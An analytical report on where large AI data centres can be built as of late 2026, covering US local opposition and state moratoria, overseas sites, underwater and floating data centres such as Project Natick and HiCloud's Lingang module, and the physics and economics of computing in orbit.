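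Tax revenue is the developers' best argument for building data centres. Those in Loudoun County, Virginia, paid about $1.2 billion in property tax in the 2026 financial year, equal to 39% of the county's budget, according to Fortune figures that Freedom Bunker cites. The county board still voted in September to pause new applications, according to a headline in DCD's *Abbott halts new Texas data center permits pending ERCOT audit*. In October Amazon gave up its plan for the Ashburn campus after residents objected. It agreed to build mainly homes and shops there, give the county 25 acres and pay $5 million into a housing fund.

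Some developers offer money directly to residents. A Pennsylvania resident said the developers of a rejected project had offered households $10,000 each, according to UA.News' *Over a quarter of Pennsylvania data center projects halted or delayed*. Such a payment compensates neighbours for noise or a spoiled view, but does not increase a town's water supply.

### How much has the opposition stopped?

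Local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 US projects worth about $130 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to *Q1 2026* (2026) by Data Center Watch, which tracks political risks to data centres. The group counted 45 projects worth $68 billion in the second quarter, TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) reports.

Estimates of cancelled investment in the third quarter differ. Heatmap Pro, a data service, counted about $130 billion for the quarter and at least $260 billion since January, according to Random Lengths News' *Data Center Cancellations Surpass $260 Billion in 2026* (2026). *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) gives $64 billion for the quarter. Planned investment is disclosed for only about 60% of projects, so every total is incomplete. Some cancelled projects may also never have had the money or power to go ahead, and delayed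 projects may still open.

So far, opposition has redirected data centre construction and perhaps slowed it, but has not stopped it. Developers started 8.4 GW of capacity from July to September, 28% less than in the previous quarter, according to Cleanview's *Data Center Construction Just Slowed for the First Time* (2026). They started another 4.6 GW in October alone, the second-highest monthly total on record. Cleanview estimates that the projects started in 2026 will cost about $1 trillion, nearly four times the investment that Heatmap Pro counts as cancelled.

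Future projects face more risk, because governments increasingly act before a developer has applied. More than 300 cities, towns and counties have imposed bans or temporary bans, according to Jefferson Public Radio. Maine came within one House vote of the first statewide ban. New York's governor then imposed the first temporary statewide ban in July by pausing state permits for data centres that draw 50 MW or more. Cleanview counts nine states whose governor or governor-elect has imposed or promised a pause. These states together have 41% of the country's planned capacity.

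### Texas pauses its boom

Texas is the most important of these states, with about a quarter of planned US AI construction, according to CNN figures cited in *Texas hits brakes on data centers* (Bickerton, 2026). Developers came for its plentiful energy, fairly cheap land and business-friendly policies. By August 2026 its main grid operator, ERCOT, had requests for 474 GW of new connections, about 90% of them for data centres. The grid's record peak demand is a little over 90 GW.

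On 3 August Texas Governor Greg Abbott, a Republican who had supported the industry, ordered an audit of all data centres seeking a grid connection. Regulators had to ask each developer about its owners, tax breaks, water, power and effects on neighbours. ERCOT, the state's grid operator, stopped its first group study of large loads and stopped giving data centres of 75 MW or more approval to start drawing power.

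The order probably exempted sites in the roughly 50 counties outside ERCOT's area, including El Paso and parts of the Panhandle, and sites that generate all their own electricity and so need no grid connection, according to National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026). Abbott narrowed the second exemption on 21 September, when he told the state's environmental agency to halt permits for data centres as well. Sites that generate their power with gas turbines need air permits.

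Democrat Gina Hinojosa defeated Abbott on 3 November after promising a moratorium. The environmental agency resumed issuing permits on 16 November, and some news reports said the whole freeze was over. But National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* found no public sign by 28 November that the grid pause had ended, so a developer could get permission to build and still be unable to connect to the grid.

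The audit has already shown how uncertain the queue is. In September ERCOT conditionally placed 204 projects, totalling 66.4 GW, in the top tier of its first group study and another 158, totalling 127.9 GW, in a second tier. It left out 373 projects, totalling 302.2 GW. KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026) reports that by 3 December 95% of the audited projects had answered ERCOT's questions, but only six of more than 400 had indicated they would let it publish their answers. ERCOT plans to finish the audit by 10 December and present it to the state's utility commission on 17 December.

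Hinojosa takes office on 19 January 2027. She wants to stop all data centre approvals until lawmakers pass rules on water, electricity, tax breaks and residents' say in projects. Her pause would cover environmental permits as well as grid connections, so developers could no longer avoid a pause by generating power on site, according to Infobae's *Texas mantendrá congelados los nuevos centros de datos* (2026). How long it lasts will depend on the legislature and the limits of her legal powers.

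### Building abroad

A company that cannot build quickly at home can look abroad. The Gulf states offer gas, sunshine, state money and governments that can approve a project without a local vote. In May 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate UAE, a planned 1 GW cluster within a 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi, with the first 200 MW due in 2026. The heat there makes cooling harder, but desalination can supply the water with little energy. An evaporative cooling tower needs 2 litres per kWh, and desalinating that much takes less than 0.01 kWh. The need for American chips is a more serious constraint, because it makes the project depend on US export licences.

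Data centres have grown in the Malaysian state of Johor partly because neighbouring Singapore paused new ones from 2019 to 2022. Johor lies just across a narrow strait, close enough to serve the same customers with little delay. It has two of the largest AI sites outside the United States, at 473 and 422 MW, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data centers near you* (2026), which uses Epoch AI's data. Their combined 895 MW exceeds the 824 MW listed for Stargate Abilene.

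In Europe, developers choose between crowded markets near users and more remote places with spare power. Ireland's grid operator made almost no new connection offers around Dublin for several years. In December 2025 the regulator began allowing new connections again for data centres that bring enough generation or batteries to match their demand. Norway and Sweden offer cold air and hydroelectric power, which suit training. The European Union requires data centres of 500 kW or more to report their energy and water use, whereas developers in Texas can keep their individual answers private.

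In 2022 China launched a national programme, "East Data, West Computing", that directs new data centres to eight hubs. Work that needs fast responses stays near the eastern cities, while storage, large calculations and other less urgent jobs can go to places such as Inner Mongolia, Gansu, Ningxia and Guizhou, where power and land are cheaper. A signal takes about 10 milliseconds to cross 2,000 km of fibre, so distance alone is rarely a problem. Huawei's Horinger campus is in one of the western hubs.

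### Why look beyond land?

The sea appeals to developers because it removes heat without using fresh water, and a site just offshore can be close to a coastal city without taking up its land. In orbit, data centres can use sunlight without a grid connection, and they have no neighbours. After Hinojosa's victory, Elon Musk, who owns the rocket company SpaceX and some of the largest data centres, wrote that data centres in space looked attractive, Infobae reports. But later that month Texas gave SpaceX an air permit for a $24 billion data centre on land at Starbase, its launch site on the Gulf coast, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*.

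## What have data centres under and on the sea shown so far?

Microsoft put its first prototype data centre in the sea off California in 2015 and left it there for 105 days (Meyer, 2020, *Microsoft hails success of its undersea data center experiment*). Since then Microsoft and the Chinese company HiCloud have run sealed servers under water for years at a time. Neither has shown that this costs less than a site on land, and their projects are tiny compared with an AI campus. The newest one, off Shanghai, probably has only 2.3 MW in operation, though news reports often describe it as a 24 MW data centre. Colossus 2, an AI campus in Memphis, has 1,246 MW.

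### Inside a sealed module

An underwater data centre is a sealed pressure vessel full of servers. A submarine cable supplies its electricity and carries data to and from the shore (Lin-gang Special Area, *UDC leader in Lin-gang launches new era of computing power upgrading*, 2025). Water pressure rises by about one atmosphere for every 10 metres of depth, so the walls and cable entries have to stay watertight for years. Oxygen and moisture corrode electronics, so Microsoft filled its vessel with nitrogen to keep them out. Technicians normally cannot get in, so a failed server stays broken until a ship raises the vessel.

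HiCloud describes how its Shanghai module gets rid of heat in Antena 3's *China a activat primul centru de date subacvatic din lume*. Coolers on the backs of the racks draw in warm air from the servers, and the heat turns a liquid refrigerant in copper pipes into gas. The gas rises to a heat exchanger at the top of the module, where it loses its heat to seawater, becomes liquid again and runs back down. HiCloud says this loop needs no electricity, though fans and power conversion still use some.

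The amount of seawater depends on how much the operator lets it warm up. Suppose a site releases 24 MW of heat and the water leaves 5°C warmer than it came in. Seawater absorbs about 4 kilojoules per kilogram for each degree, so the site needs

24,000 kW ÷ (4 kJ/kg per °C × 5°C) = 1,200 kg per second,

or 1.2 tonnes. All of it goes back into the sea. An evaporative cooling tower for the same load would need about 1.2 million litres of fresh water a day.

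### Microsoft's experiment off Orkney

In 2018, Microsoft began its main undersea test, part of its Project Natick research programme, by sinking a vessel the length of a shipping container off Scotland's Orkney Islands. The vessel held 12 racks of servers and lay 36 metres down, according to Data Center Frontier's *Microsoft*. Nobody touched it for two years, and Microsoft raised it in July 2020. Six of its 855 servers had failed. heise online's *Microsoft no longer sinks servers in the sea* reports that eight of the 135 servers Microsoft ran on land with the same hardware had failed.

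The failure rate was 0.7% under water and 5.9% on land, or roughly one-eighth as high under water. This difference is unlikely to be due to luck. If both groups had been equally reliable, eight or more of the 14 failures would have fallen in the small land group only about once in 7,000 trials. With only 14 failures, the size of the benefit is much less certain. The land failure rate could be anywhere from about 3 to 24 times the underwater rate (95% confidence interval).

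The experiment also could not show why the underwater servers lasted longer, because their conditions differed from those of the land servers in several ways at once. Microsoft suspected the nitrogen and the absence of people who bump into components, and heise online adds the steady, cool temperature. An operator could fill a locked room on land with nitrogen, and Microsoft hoped to apply its findings to land-based data centres. The reliability result therefore only weakly supports putting servers in the sea.

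Microsoft has never fully explained why it ended Project Natick. Noelle Walsh, who ran its data centre operations, said that the project had worked but that she was not building undersea data centres anywhere, according to DCD's *Microsoft confirms Project Natick underwater data center is no more*. Cost is a plausible reason. The project's manager, Ben Cutler, said in 2020 that, in his economic model, failures were rare enough for the vessel to more than break even with a data centre on land. But Data Center Knowledge's *Microsoft Finds Underwater Data Centers Practical* noted that Microsoft had not said whether the vessel was cheaper. Experts later said in ITPro's *Microsoft scrapped its 'Project Natick' underwater data center trial* that the idea had never been truly feasible for businesses.

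### Hainan

HiCloud, a subsidiary of the marine equipment company Highlander, started an undersea data centre off the island province of Hainan in December 2022. It lies more than 30 metres underwater, according to Xinhua's *World's first wind-powered commercial underwater data center project launched in Shanghai* (2025). The company plans to install 100 pods in three phases. *Data hubs advance digital economy* (Wang and Chen, 2025) reports that it finished the first phase in November 2023 and opened an AI computing centre there in February 2025. The centre's customers include Alibaba Cloud.

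HiCloud's claimed savings give a rough idea of the first phase's size. Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Underwater data center linked to offshore wind farm off Shanghai coast* reports savings of 3.4 million kWh of electricity and 26,000 tonnes of water a year. The electricity saving corresponds to an average computing load of 1.1 MW if the PUE is 1.15 instead of 1.5, and the water saving corresponds to 1.5 MW at 2 litres per kWh.

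The AI cluster is also small compared with Colossus 2, which has 1,475,000 H100e. HiCloud gives the cluster's capacity as 675 petaflops (675 × 10¹⁵ operations per second). That is about 340 H100e if the company means operations on 8-bit numbers, and about twice as many if it means 16-bit numbers.

HiCloud's general manager, Su Yang, told Xinhua in June 2025 that no server at Hainan had failed and that the site had needed no maintenance. This is hard to compare with Microsoft's result without knowing how many servers there were and how long each had run. Gao Qingpeng, a researcher at a Chinese government think tank, told Wang and Chen that commercial underwater data centres were still at an exploratory stage.

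### Does Lingang have 2.3 MW or 24 MW?

HiCloud's second site is 10 km off Lingang, a special economic zone in Shanghai, beside a wind farm with more than 50 turbines. The plan in June 2025 was to build a 2.3 MW demonstration and then expand to 24 MW, for 1.6 billion yuan (about $226 million) in total.

Later reports differ on how much of this exists. In October 2025, Shanghai Municipal Government's *China completes construction of world's first wind-powered underwater data center* (2025) described the completed project as having a capacity of 24 MW. In February 2026, Zhang's *World's First 'Offshore Wind Direct-Linked' Underwater Data Center Goes Online in Shanghai* (2026) reported that a first phase of 2.3 MW was operating, with one module. After the commercial launch in May, Tom's Hardware's *China says 'world's first' offshore wind-powered underwater data center* described a 24 MW facility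 in full operation, and The Indian Express' *How China built world's first wind-powered underwater data centre off Shanghai* stated that the site had grown from 2.3 to 24 MW.

The lower figure is much more likely. In late June, Caixin Global's *Beneath the Sea, China Tests the Future of AI Power* (2026) reported that the second phase would break ground later in the year. The source is an AI-generated digest of the magazine's article, so it deserves some caution, but it agrees with Zhang's report and the original plan.

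The number of racks also supports the 2.3 MW figure. Назаров put it at 192 in *192 сервера и нулевые затраты энергии* (November 2026). At 2.3 MW, each rack would draw about 12 kW, which is normal for an air-cooled data centre. At 24 MW, each would draw 125 kW, far too much for the air coolers that HiCloud describes.

Reports also differ on the depth. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce gives 10 metres, and Tom's Hardware gives 35. Caixin Global says the steel structure holding the module is 32 metres tall. If that is its full height from the seabed, the module cannot be 35 metres down. The larger figure may come from confusion with the Hainan data centre.

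### Lingang's electricity and cost

Two 35-kilovolt cables serve the site, which can also draw on the onshore grid and diesel generators. The developers say more than 95% of its electricity is renewable. But HiCloud has to buy its wind power through the state grid at about 0.75 yuan (11 US cents) per kWh, which Caixin Global says is more than double the cost of direct supply from the wind farm. Buying directly would save HiCloud far more than it claims to save through seawater cooling.

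The developers claim that the design uses 22.8% less electricity than a land site, with a PUE of no more than 1.15. These figures imply a comparison with a land site whose PUE is

1.15 ÷ (1 − 0.228) ≈ 1.49.

China Daily's *Waves with world's first wind power undersea data center* (2026) cites a similar comparison by Li Zhen of Tsinghua University, who estimates that cooling takes about a third of the electricity in a conventional data centre and would take a tenth under water. The best operators on land already use less than a tenth for cooling. Google's average PUE of 1.09 means that cooling and all other overhead take 8% of its data centres' electricity.

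Lingang's budget of 1.6 billion yuan comes to $9.4 million per MW if the site reaches 24 MW. Epoch AI estimates that the building, land and utility works for a US site cost $12 million per MW. Lingang would be cheaper if its budget covers the same things, but it is unclear whether the budget includes servers, and construction costs in China differ from those in the US.

Several outlets agree on the location, the developer and the budget, and China Telecom has installed AI chips in the module. The efficiency figures all come from the developers, and the power usage effectiveness (PUE) of 1.15 is a design target. An independent measurement over a full year would be much better evidence.

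HiCloud has also signed an agreement to work on a 500 MW underwater data centre, according to BGR's *China's New Underwater Data Center Has An Unexpected Power Source*. That is more than 200 times the capacity operating at Lingang. 海兰信's *2025 年半年度报告* (2025), the half-year report of HiCloud's parent company, says that the technical risk is now fairly low, but that large-scale expansion is still risky because the sea is a complex environment and the projects combine many systems. It also says that conditions at sea can delay construction. Funding may be another limit, as by 2025 HiCloud had raised little more than 100 million yuan from investors, about a sixteenth of Lingang's budget.

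### Barges, ships and wave power

A floating data centre keeps its servers above the waterline, where technicians can reach them, and uses the water only for cooling. The simplest kind is a barge at a quay with power and fibre from the shore. Nautilus Data Technologies opened one at Stockton, California, in 2021, with a capacity of about 7 MW. Pumps send river water through a heat exchanger, where it absorbs heat from a separate loop that cools the servers. The water then returns to the river.

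A converted ship can work the same way and move to another port if necessary. In July 2025 the Japanese shipping company Mitsui O.S.K. Lines and the energy company Kinetics agreed to develop one with a capacity of up to 73 MW, which they aimed to open in 2027. A ship needs almost no land, but it still needs tens of megawatts at the quay, which may be as hard to get there as on land. One solution is to moor a floating power station beside it.

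Panthalassa, a start-up backed by the investor Peter Thiel, is developing platforms that would float far offshore, generate their own electricity from waves and use the ocean for cooling, so they would not need a grid. Seetao's *Commercial use of Shanghai Lingang Underwater Data Center* (2026) gives the name of Panthalassa's latest model as Ocean-3. It also mentions Aikido, a company that combines AI computing with floating wind turbines.

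A platform far from any fibre cable has to send and receive data by satellite. The connection is fast enough for a chatbot, because a thousand-word answer is only a few kilobytes of text, but far too slow to train one model across several platforms.

Free electricity also saves only about 7% of a large campus's annual cost. If everything else cost the same, a platform with free power would lose its cost advantage once calm seas or repairs kept its chips idle for 7% more of the time than on land. Batteries could cover short calm periods, but they add to the cost.

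The table gives the latest known status of the main projects.

| Project | Status | As of |
|---|---|---|
| Natick, Scotland (Microsoft) | Ended | June 2024 |
| Hainan (HiCloud) | Operating | June 2026 |
| Lingang, first phase (HiCloud) | Operating, 2.3 MW | November 2026 |
| Lingang, second phase (HiCloud) | Planned, expansion to 24 MW | June 2026 |
| Larger underwater site (HiCloud) | Agreement signed, 500 MW | June 2026 |
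| Ocean-3 (Panthalassa) | In development | June 2026 |
| Converted ship (Mitsui O.S.K. Lines and Kinetics) | Planned for 2027 | July 2025 |

### How serious are the objections?

Repair is manageable if Microsoft's result holds for AI hardware. A module would lose less than 2% of its servers in five years at the failure rate of Microsoft's underwater servers, compared with about 14% at the rate of the group on land. AI racks may lose more capacity, because a single fault can idle several linked chips.

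Replacing old chips is harder at sea than on land, where crews can change one rack at a time. An operator at sea may have to lift the whole module, and Lingang's weighs 1,950 tons. According to Zhang, a crane ship lowered it at 0.1 metres a minute, with a gap of 18 cm between the legs of its frame and the piles in the seabed. A 24 MW site would need about ten modules of this size. Caixin Global reports that Lingang's surface platform makes maintenance cheaper, but the platform holds the power equipment, and the servers are still below it. Operators who leave old chips in place to avoid this work miss the gains in computing per watt from newer chips.

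Local warming depends mainly on the current. A current of half a metre per second carries about 50 tonnes of water a second through an area 10 metres square. If the heat mixed evenly into that flow, 24 MW would warm the water by 0.12°C and 500 MW would warm it by 2.5°C, so a large site would have to spread its modules out. HiCloud says the water around its Hainan site has warmed by less than 1°C. BGR notes that warm water from power plants can change oxygen levels and reduce the number and variety of animals nearby. Power plants release far more heat than today's modules, but the same effects could matter at a large site or in a sheltered bay.

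Salt water corrodes metal, and marine life grows on submerged surfaces. Microsoft's vessel came up covered in algae, barnacles and sea anemones. Growth on a heat exchanger acts as insulation, so the operator has to remove it or accept worse cooling. Data Center Knowledge reports that fast currents off Orkney limited the growth, so two years there are weak evidence of how a vessel would fare over ten years in the warm water off Hainan.

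Anchors and fishing gear cause most damage to submarine cables. A second cable provides a backup, as at the Lingang data centre, but one dragging anchor can damage both. Whoever controls the shore end of the cables can also cut the data centre's power.

Sound is a less obvious risk. In 2024, researchers at the University of Florida and colleagues showed that an underwater loudspeaker could disrupt hard disks in a submerged enclosure from about 6 metres away. Solid-state drives are largely unaffected because they have no moving parts.

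### Where could it make sense?

A data centre can use seawater for cooling without being in the sea. Google has pumped seawater through heat exchangers at its site in Hamina, Finland, since 2011, and technicians there can reach the servers on foot. An undersea module is therefore worth considering mainly where even coastal land is scarce.

Shanghai is such a place, but much of its computing could go elsewhere. Caixin Global reports that in May 2026 China Telecom moved computing tasks from Lingang to Karamay, more than 4,000 km away in western China, and cut the power use of its Shanghai facility by 75%. Such transfers are still experimental. If they become routine, only work that needs very fast responses or has to stay in the city will justify the extra trouble of building offshore.

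The savings are too small to change this for a large AI campus. Land is a small part of the cost, and a 22.8% cut in electricity use would lower annual costs by less than 2%. Canakci (2026) reports in *World's 1st wind-powered underwater data center in China* that industry experts consider the idea technically viable but hard to scale economically.

Undersea modules are suited to running a few megawatts, perhaps tens, of inference and cloud services for crowded coastal cities short of fresh water. Barges and ships suit the same cities, as well as operators who want to replace their chips often. Lingang's second phase would be the first real test of whether the undersea design can be scaled up, but even at 24 MW the site would have less than a quarter of the power of one building at Abilene.

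## Can large-scale computing work in orbit?

Small computers already run AI models in orbit. In November 2025 the US start-up Starcloud launched a satellite carrying an Nvidia H100, the chip on which the unit H100e is based, and soon trained a small language model on it. By comparison, the Colossus 2 data centre has computing capacity equivalent to 1,475,000 H100s. Computing on that scale is physically possible in orbit, but satellites with even one megawatt of computing exist only as designs. Running finished models in orbit looks much more practical than training new ones, because one satellite could hold a complete model, while a frontier training run needs thousands of machines working together.

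### How much sunlight does a megawatt need?

Above the atmosphere, a surface that faces the Sun receives 1,361 watts per square metre. With solar cells that convert 30% of this into electricity, a megawatt needs

1,000,000 W ÷ (1,361 W/m² × 0.30) ≈ 2,450 m² of panel.

Most designs use a dawn-dusk sun-synchronous orbit, a near-polar orbit that follows the line between day and night and keeps a satellite in sunlight almost all the time. A panel there can receive up to eight times as much solar energy a year as one on the ground at mid-latitudes, according to *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues, 2025), the feasibility study for Google's Project Suncatcher. The advantage falls to about 5.4 times when the comparison is with a sunny place where panels average a quarter of their rated power.

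A real satellite needs more panel area than the simple calculation suggests. Turyshev (2026), in *Orbital Data Centers*, estimates 5,640 m² for each megawatt that reaches the computers, allowing for the satellite's own power use, power-conversion losses and the ageing of the cells. At that rate, matching the 1,246 MW of Colossus 2 would take about 7 km² of panels.

Even in this orbit, a satellite passes through Earth's shadow on each orbit around one of the solstices, because Earth's axis is tilted. At 650 km, the height in Google's design, Turyshev's formula for eclipses implies up to 20 minutes of darkness in each 98-minute orbit, for about three months of the year. An operator could carry batteries, or stop the chips during eclipses and lose about 4% of the year's computing. Bargatin, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Tether-Based Architecture for Solar-Powered Orbital AI Data Centers*, avoid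 eclipses by choosing a height of about 1,600 km, but radiation is stronger there.

Solar power is the best-proven part of the idea of computing in orbit. SpaceX's Starship rocket has put 26 of the company's latest Starlink communications satellites into orbit, according to Asianet Newsable's *Stocktwits Space Race Weekly*. Outside estimates of the power from each satellite's solar panels range from 60 to 100 kW, about half to three-quarters of what a Blackwell rack draws.

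### Where does the heat go?

On land, air and water carry heat out of a data centre. A satellite has neither around it, so it must radiate all its heat as infrared light. The Stefan-Boltzmann law gives the power that a surface radiates:

P = ε × σ × A × T⁴

Here ε is the emissivity (1 for a perfect radiator), σ is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ W/m²K⁴, A is the area in square metres and T is the temperature in kelvin. At 300 K, or 27°C, a panel with an emissivity of 0.9 sheds 413 watts per square metre from each side, or about 830 watts from both. Shedding a megawatt therefore takes about 1,200 m² of panel. *As Electorate Rejects Terrestrial Data Centers, Satellite Industry Considers Space Compute* (Saxena, 2026) gives almost the same figure.

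The temperature is raised to the fourth power, so a slightly hotter radiator can be much smaller. These figures assume two-sided panels with the same emissivity:

| Radiator temperature | Heat shed per m² | Area per megawatt |
|---|---|---|
| 27°C | 830 W | 1,200 m² |
| 45°C | 1,050 W | 960 m² |
| 60°C | 1,260 W | 800 m² |
| 77°C | 1,530 W | 650 m² |
| 97°C | 1,910 W | 520 m² |

The radiator also absorbs heat from the Sun and the Earth. If it faced the Sun directly, 1,361 watts would fall on each square metre, more than the panel emits at 27°C, so engineers would turn its edge towards the Sun. Earth's infrared radiation is harder to avoid. Turyshev calculates that a radiator has to be 25% larger if it absorbs 20% as much heat as it emits, and 67% larger if it absorbs 40%.

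Chips limit how hot the radiator can get. Heat flows only from hot to cold, so a chip has to be hotter than its coolant, and the coolant hotter than the radiator. Elon Musk has said that GPUs are designed to run at 370 K (97°C). *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (van Berkel, 2026) uses that figure as the radiator's temperature in a rough estimate, but the chips would then have to run hotter than 370 K.

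Gaalema, Indyk and Staley (2026), in *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels*, estimate how coolant temperature affects the energy use of Nvidia's Rubin chip. With ordinary liquid cooling, coolant at 60°C brings the chip close to its limit of 105°C, and warmer coolant forces it to slow down. Hot transistors also leak more current and need a higher voltage. The researchers estimate that the chip uses 0.213 joules per token (a word or part of a word) with coolant at 45°C and 0.274 joules at 60°C.

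On these figures, raising the radiator temperature from 45 to 60°C cuts the radiator area needed per watt by 17% but raises the energy used per token by 29%. For the same output, the satellite would need about 7% more radiator area and 29% more solar panel area. The exact result is uncertain because the chip figures are extrapolated from a single published operating point. Hotter radiators would still be worthwhile if engineers found a way to move heat from chip to radiator with a smaller drop in temperature.

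Large radiators are also easy targets for small meteoroids and debris. If particles pierce each square metre φ times a year on average, the chance that a radiator of area A gets through t years without a hole is

e^(−φ × A × t).

Doubling a radiator's area squares its probability of not leaking, so a large radiator is far more likely to leak. Designers therefore divide the cooling system into sections that can be shut off separately, which adds valves, sensors and weight.

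### Do ordinary chips survive the radiation?

Fast particles harm chips in two ways. Over the years they build up electric charge in a chip's insulating layers, which degrades the chip. A single particle can also flip a bit, changing a stored number or the result of a calculation. Manufacturers sell radiation-resistant chips, but van Berkel notes that these are several generations behind, so orbital data centres would have to use ordinary ones.

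Agüera y Arcas and colleagues tested Google's Trillium TPU in a proton beam at the University of California, Davis. They estimate that a chip in the orbit they considered, behind the equivalent of 10 mm of aluminium, would receive about 150 rad (a unit of absorbed radiation) a year, or 750 rad in a five-year mission. The high-bandwidth memory beside the processor was the first part to show faults from accumulated dose, at 2,000 rad, which is 2.7 times the five-year dose. All the other tests still ran correctly at the highest dose tried, 15,000 rad on a single chip.

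Errors from single particles are a bigger problem for training than for inference. A typical AI workload had one silent error, a wrong result without any warning, for about every 17 rad of radiation. In orbit, that would be about nine errors per chip each year. If the chip gives one answer a second, fewer than one in three million answers would be wrong, which an inference service can probably tolerate.

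But a training run on 100,000 such chips would have a silent error every 36 seconds and, about every 90 seconds, a memory error that the chip can detect but not correct. Memory errors of this kind stopped Google's tests. Training in orbit would therefore need software that finds and repairs errors without restarting the whole run, which the researchers say needs further study. The test beam contained only protons, whereas cosmic rays also include heavier particles.

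The radiation dose depends strongly on altitude. Bargatin and colleagues estimate about 1,000 rad a year for their 1,600 km orbit, behind 2 cm of water and aluminium. After two years there, Google's memory would have received the dose at which it faltered, and after five years it would have received 5,000 rad. Bargatin and colleagues point out that some commercial GPUs survived 6,000 rad in earlier NASA tests without permanent failure, though they sometimes had to be restarted.

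### Why is training harder than inference?

A satellite that runs a trained model exchanges only questions and answers with the ground. Van Berkel thinks it is reasonable to aim for one large model per satellite, so that the satellites don't need to work together. Bargatin and colleagues estimate that 2 MW of inference would need about 20 gigabits per second (Gb/s) of traffic to the ground, and NASA sent data from orbit by laser at 200 Gb/s in 2023. Clouds block lasers, so an operator would need ground stations in several regions, or a relay through satellites that use radio.

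In training, each machine works on a different part of a batch of text and calculates how the model's weights should change. The machines then have to average their results before they can start the next batch. Van Berkel models this for a trillion weights, on 8,000 racks on the ground and on 8,000 satellites with about the same power each. The network's limit is its bisection bandwidth, the amount of data that can pass between its two halves each second:

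maximum speed = bisection bandwidth × calculations per byte that crosses.

With a million tokens in each batch, the machines do about 500,000 calculations for each byte that crosses. On the ground, a dense web of cables carries 28,800 terabytes a second between the halves. This is more than enough, so the chips themselves set the speed, at about 2,000 × 10¹⁸ calculations per second. In orbit, van Berkel first assumes a flat grid in which each satellite has a 100 Gb/s laser link to each of four neighbours, as fast as Starlink's present links. The halves can then exchange only 2.25 terabytes a second, which gives

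2.25 × 10¹² bytes/s × 500,000 ≈ 1.1 × 10¹⁸ calculations per second.

The satellites would be about 1,800 times slower than the racks, and nearly all their chips would sit idle.

### Flying within a kilometre

Google proposes flying the satellites very close together so that fast laser links can connect them. A laser beam spreads out as it travels, so the power received falls with the square of the distance. A typical link over 5,000 km delivers less than two millionths of a watt. The fast optical equipment used in data centres needs more than a hundred times as much, and could get it at distances up to about 300 km. This equipment sends 24 wavelengths of light through one telescope, each carrying 400 Gb/s, for a total of nearly 10 terabits per second (Tb/s).

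Even shorter distances allow several beams between the same two satellites. A telescope opening 10 cm wide has room for four beams when the satellites are 1.25 km apart and 16 when they are 320 metres apart. In the laboratory, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues sent 800 Gb/s in each direction over a short path through air, but the 10 Tb/s link is still a design.

The researchers' example formation has 81 satellites within a radius of 1 km, with neighbours 100 to 200 metres apart. Each satellite follows a slightly different orbit, but all take the same time to circle the Earth. The formation therefore stretches and shrinks twice in every orbit and returns to its starting shape without the satellites using their engines. Earth's bulge at the equator slowly pulls the formation apart. The researchers calculate that, with a small change to the formation's shape, correcting this would require a satellite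 to change its speed by less than 3 metres per second a year for each kilometre it is from the centre. These results come from simulations that leave out smaller effects such as air drag.

At 100 kW per satellite, an 81-satellite cluster would have about 8 MW of power, which is small by the standards of frontier training. Van Berkel's 8,000 satellites would need a formation with a radius of about 10 km at the same spacing, and at least 32,000 laser beams that each stay on target.

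The table uses van Berkel's formula to show how many times slower training would be in orbit than on the ground, with Google's links as well as Starlink's. In the cube, each satellite has six neighbours.

| Speed of each link | Flat grid | Cube |
|---|---|---|
| 100 Gb/s (Starlink, in orbit) | 1,800 | 400 |
| 800 Gb/s (Google, in the laboratory) | 220 | 50 |
| 10 Tb/s (Google's design) | 18 | 4 |

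Van Berkel concludes that training could cost over 100 times as much in orbit, but that figure assumes the links in the first row. With Google's planned links, his model gives a far smaller penalty. Larger batches would reduce it further, because the machines would exchange data less often for the same amount of calculation. With ten million tokens per batch, training on the flat grid with 10 Tb/s links would take only about twice as long as on the ground. However, very large batches eventually make training less effective.

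Other assumptions in the model are too favourable to the satellites. The usual averaging methods on such a grid send data across the middle more than once, and a message may have to pass through dozens of satellites. The flat grid is also a better match for Google's formation, which lies in a single plane. Van Berkel considers competitive frontier training in orbit not credible within two to three years, and optimistic even within ten. The first judgement seems safe, because nobody has yet flown the links or the formation. Whether the second holds depends mostly on how quickly optical links improve.

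### Three ways to build it

The most conventional design is a satellite with separate solar panels, computers and radiators. SpaceX's planned data centre satellites would each have 175 kW of computing on average and up to 250 kW at peak, with liquid-cooled radiators that unfold in orbit, according to Live Trading News' *One Million Satellites, 175 Gigawatts*. At 60°C, the radiators would need about 200 m² of panel to handle the peak. About 7,100 of these satellites would match the IT power of Colossus 2.

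Weight is the main difficulty. Turyshev estimates 34 to 59 kg for each kilowatt of computing, while Musk's target of 100 kW per ton means 10 kg. Much of the difference comes from the solar panels. Turyshev assumes that panels produce 30 to 165 watts per kilogram, counting the weight of their supports, a range he takes from another work's survey of spacecraft. At 100 watts per kilogram, the panels and supports for one kilowatt would weigh 10 kg, which is Musk's target for the entire system.

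Gaalema and colleagues propose a thin panel that combines solar cells on the front, chips behind them and a radiator on the back. Water inside the panel would carry heat across it without pumps, by evaporating near the chips and condensing on cooler surfaces. Each panel would cover 2.9 m² and supply 1 kW to its chips. One Starship could carry a roll of about 16,000 panels that unrolls to 20 metres by 2.2 km.

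The large radiator would keep the chips at about 40°C, where they work efficiently. It also holds up the solar cells, so the researchers expect their panels to produce 506 watts per kilogram. But the design assumes custom versions of nearly every component and uninterrupted sunlight at an altitude of 1,000 km, where Turyshev's formula gives eclipses of up to 13 minutes for about two months a year.

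Bargatin and colleagues propose a chain of thousands of small computers, each with its own solar panels and radiator, hanging vertically in orbit. Gravity is slightly stronger at the lower end, and the upper end tends to swing outwards, so the chain stays taut without a rigid frame. The panels are set at a slight angle to each other, so the pressure of sunlight turns them back towards the Sun if they twist. In a simulation, the impact of a 0.1-gram meteoroid twisted a chain of 101 computers by only about 0.3° once the motion had spread along it.

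The estimate of the chain's weight looks optimistic. Each 2 kW computer is supposed to weigh about 10 kg, including 2 kg of solar panels and 5 kg of radiator. That leaves 3 kg for the chips, the coolant and the radiation shield. A 2 cm layer of water around a box 20 cm wide would weigh almost 6 kg by itself.

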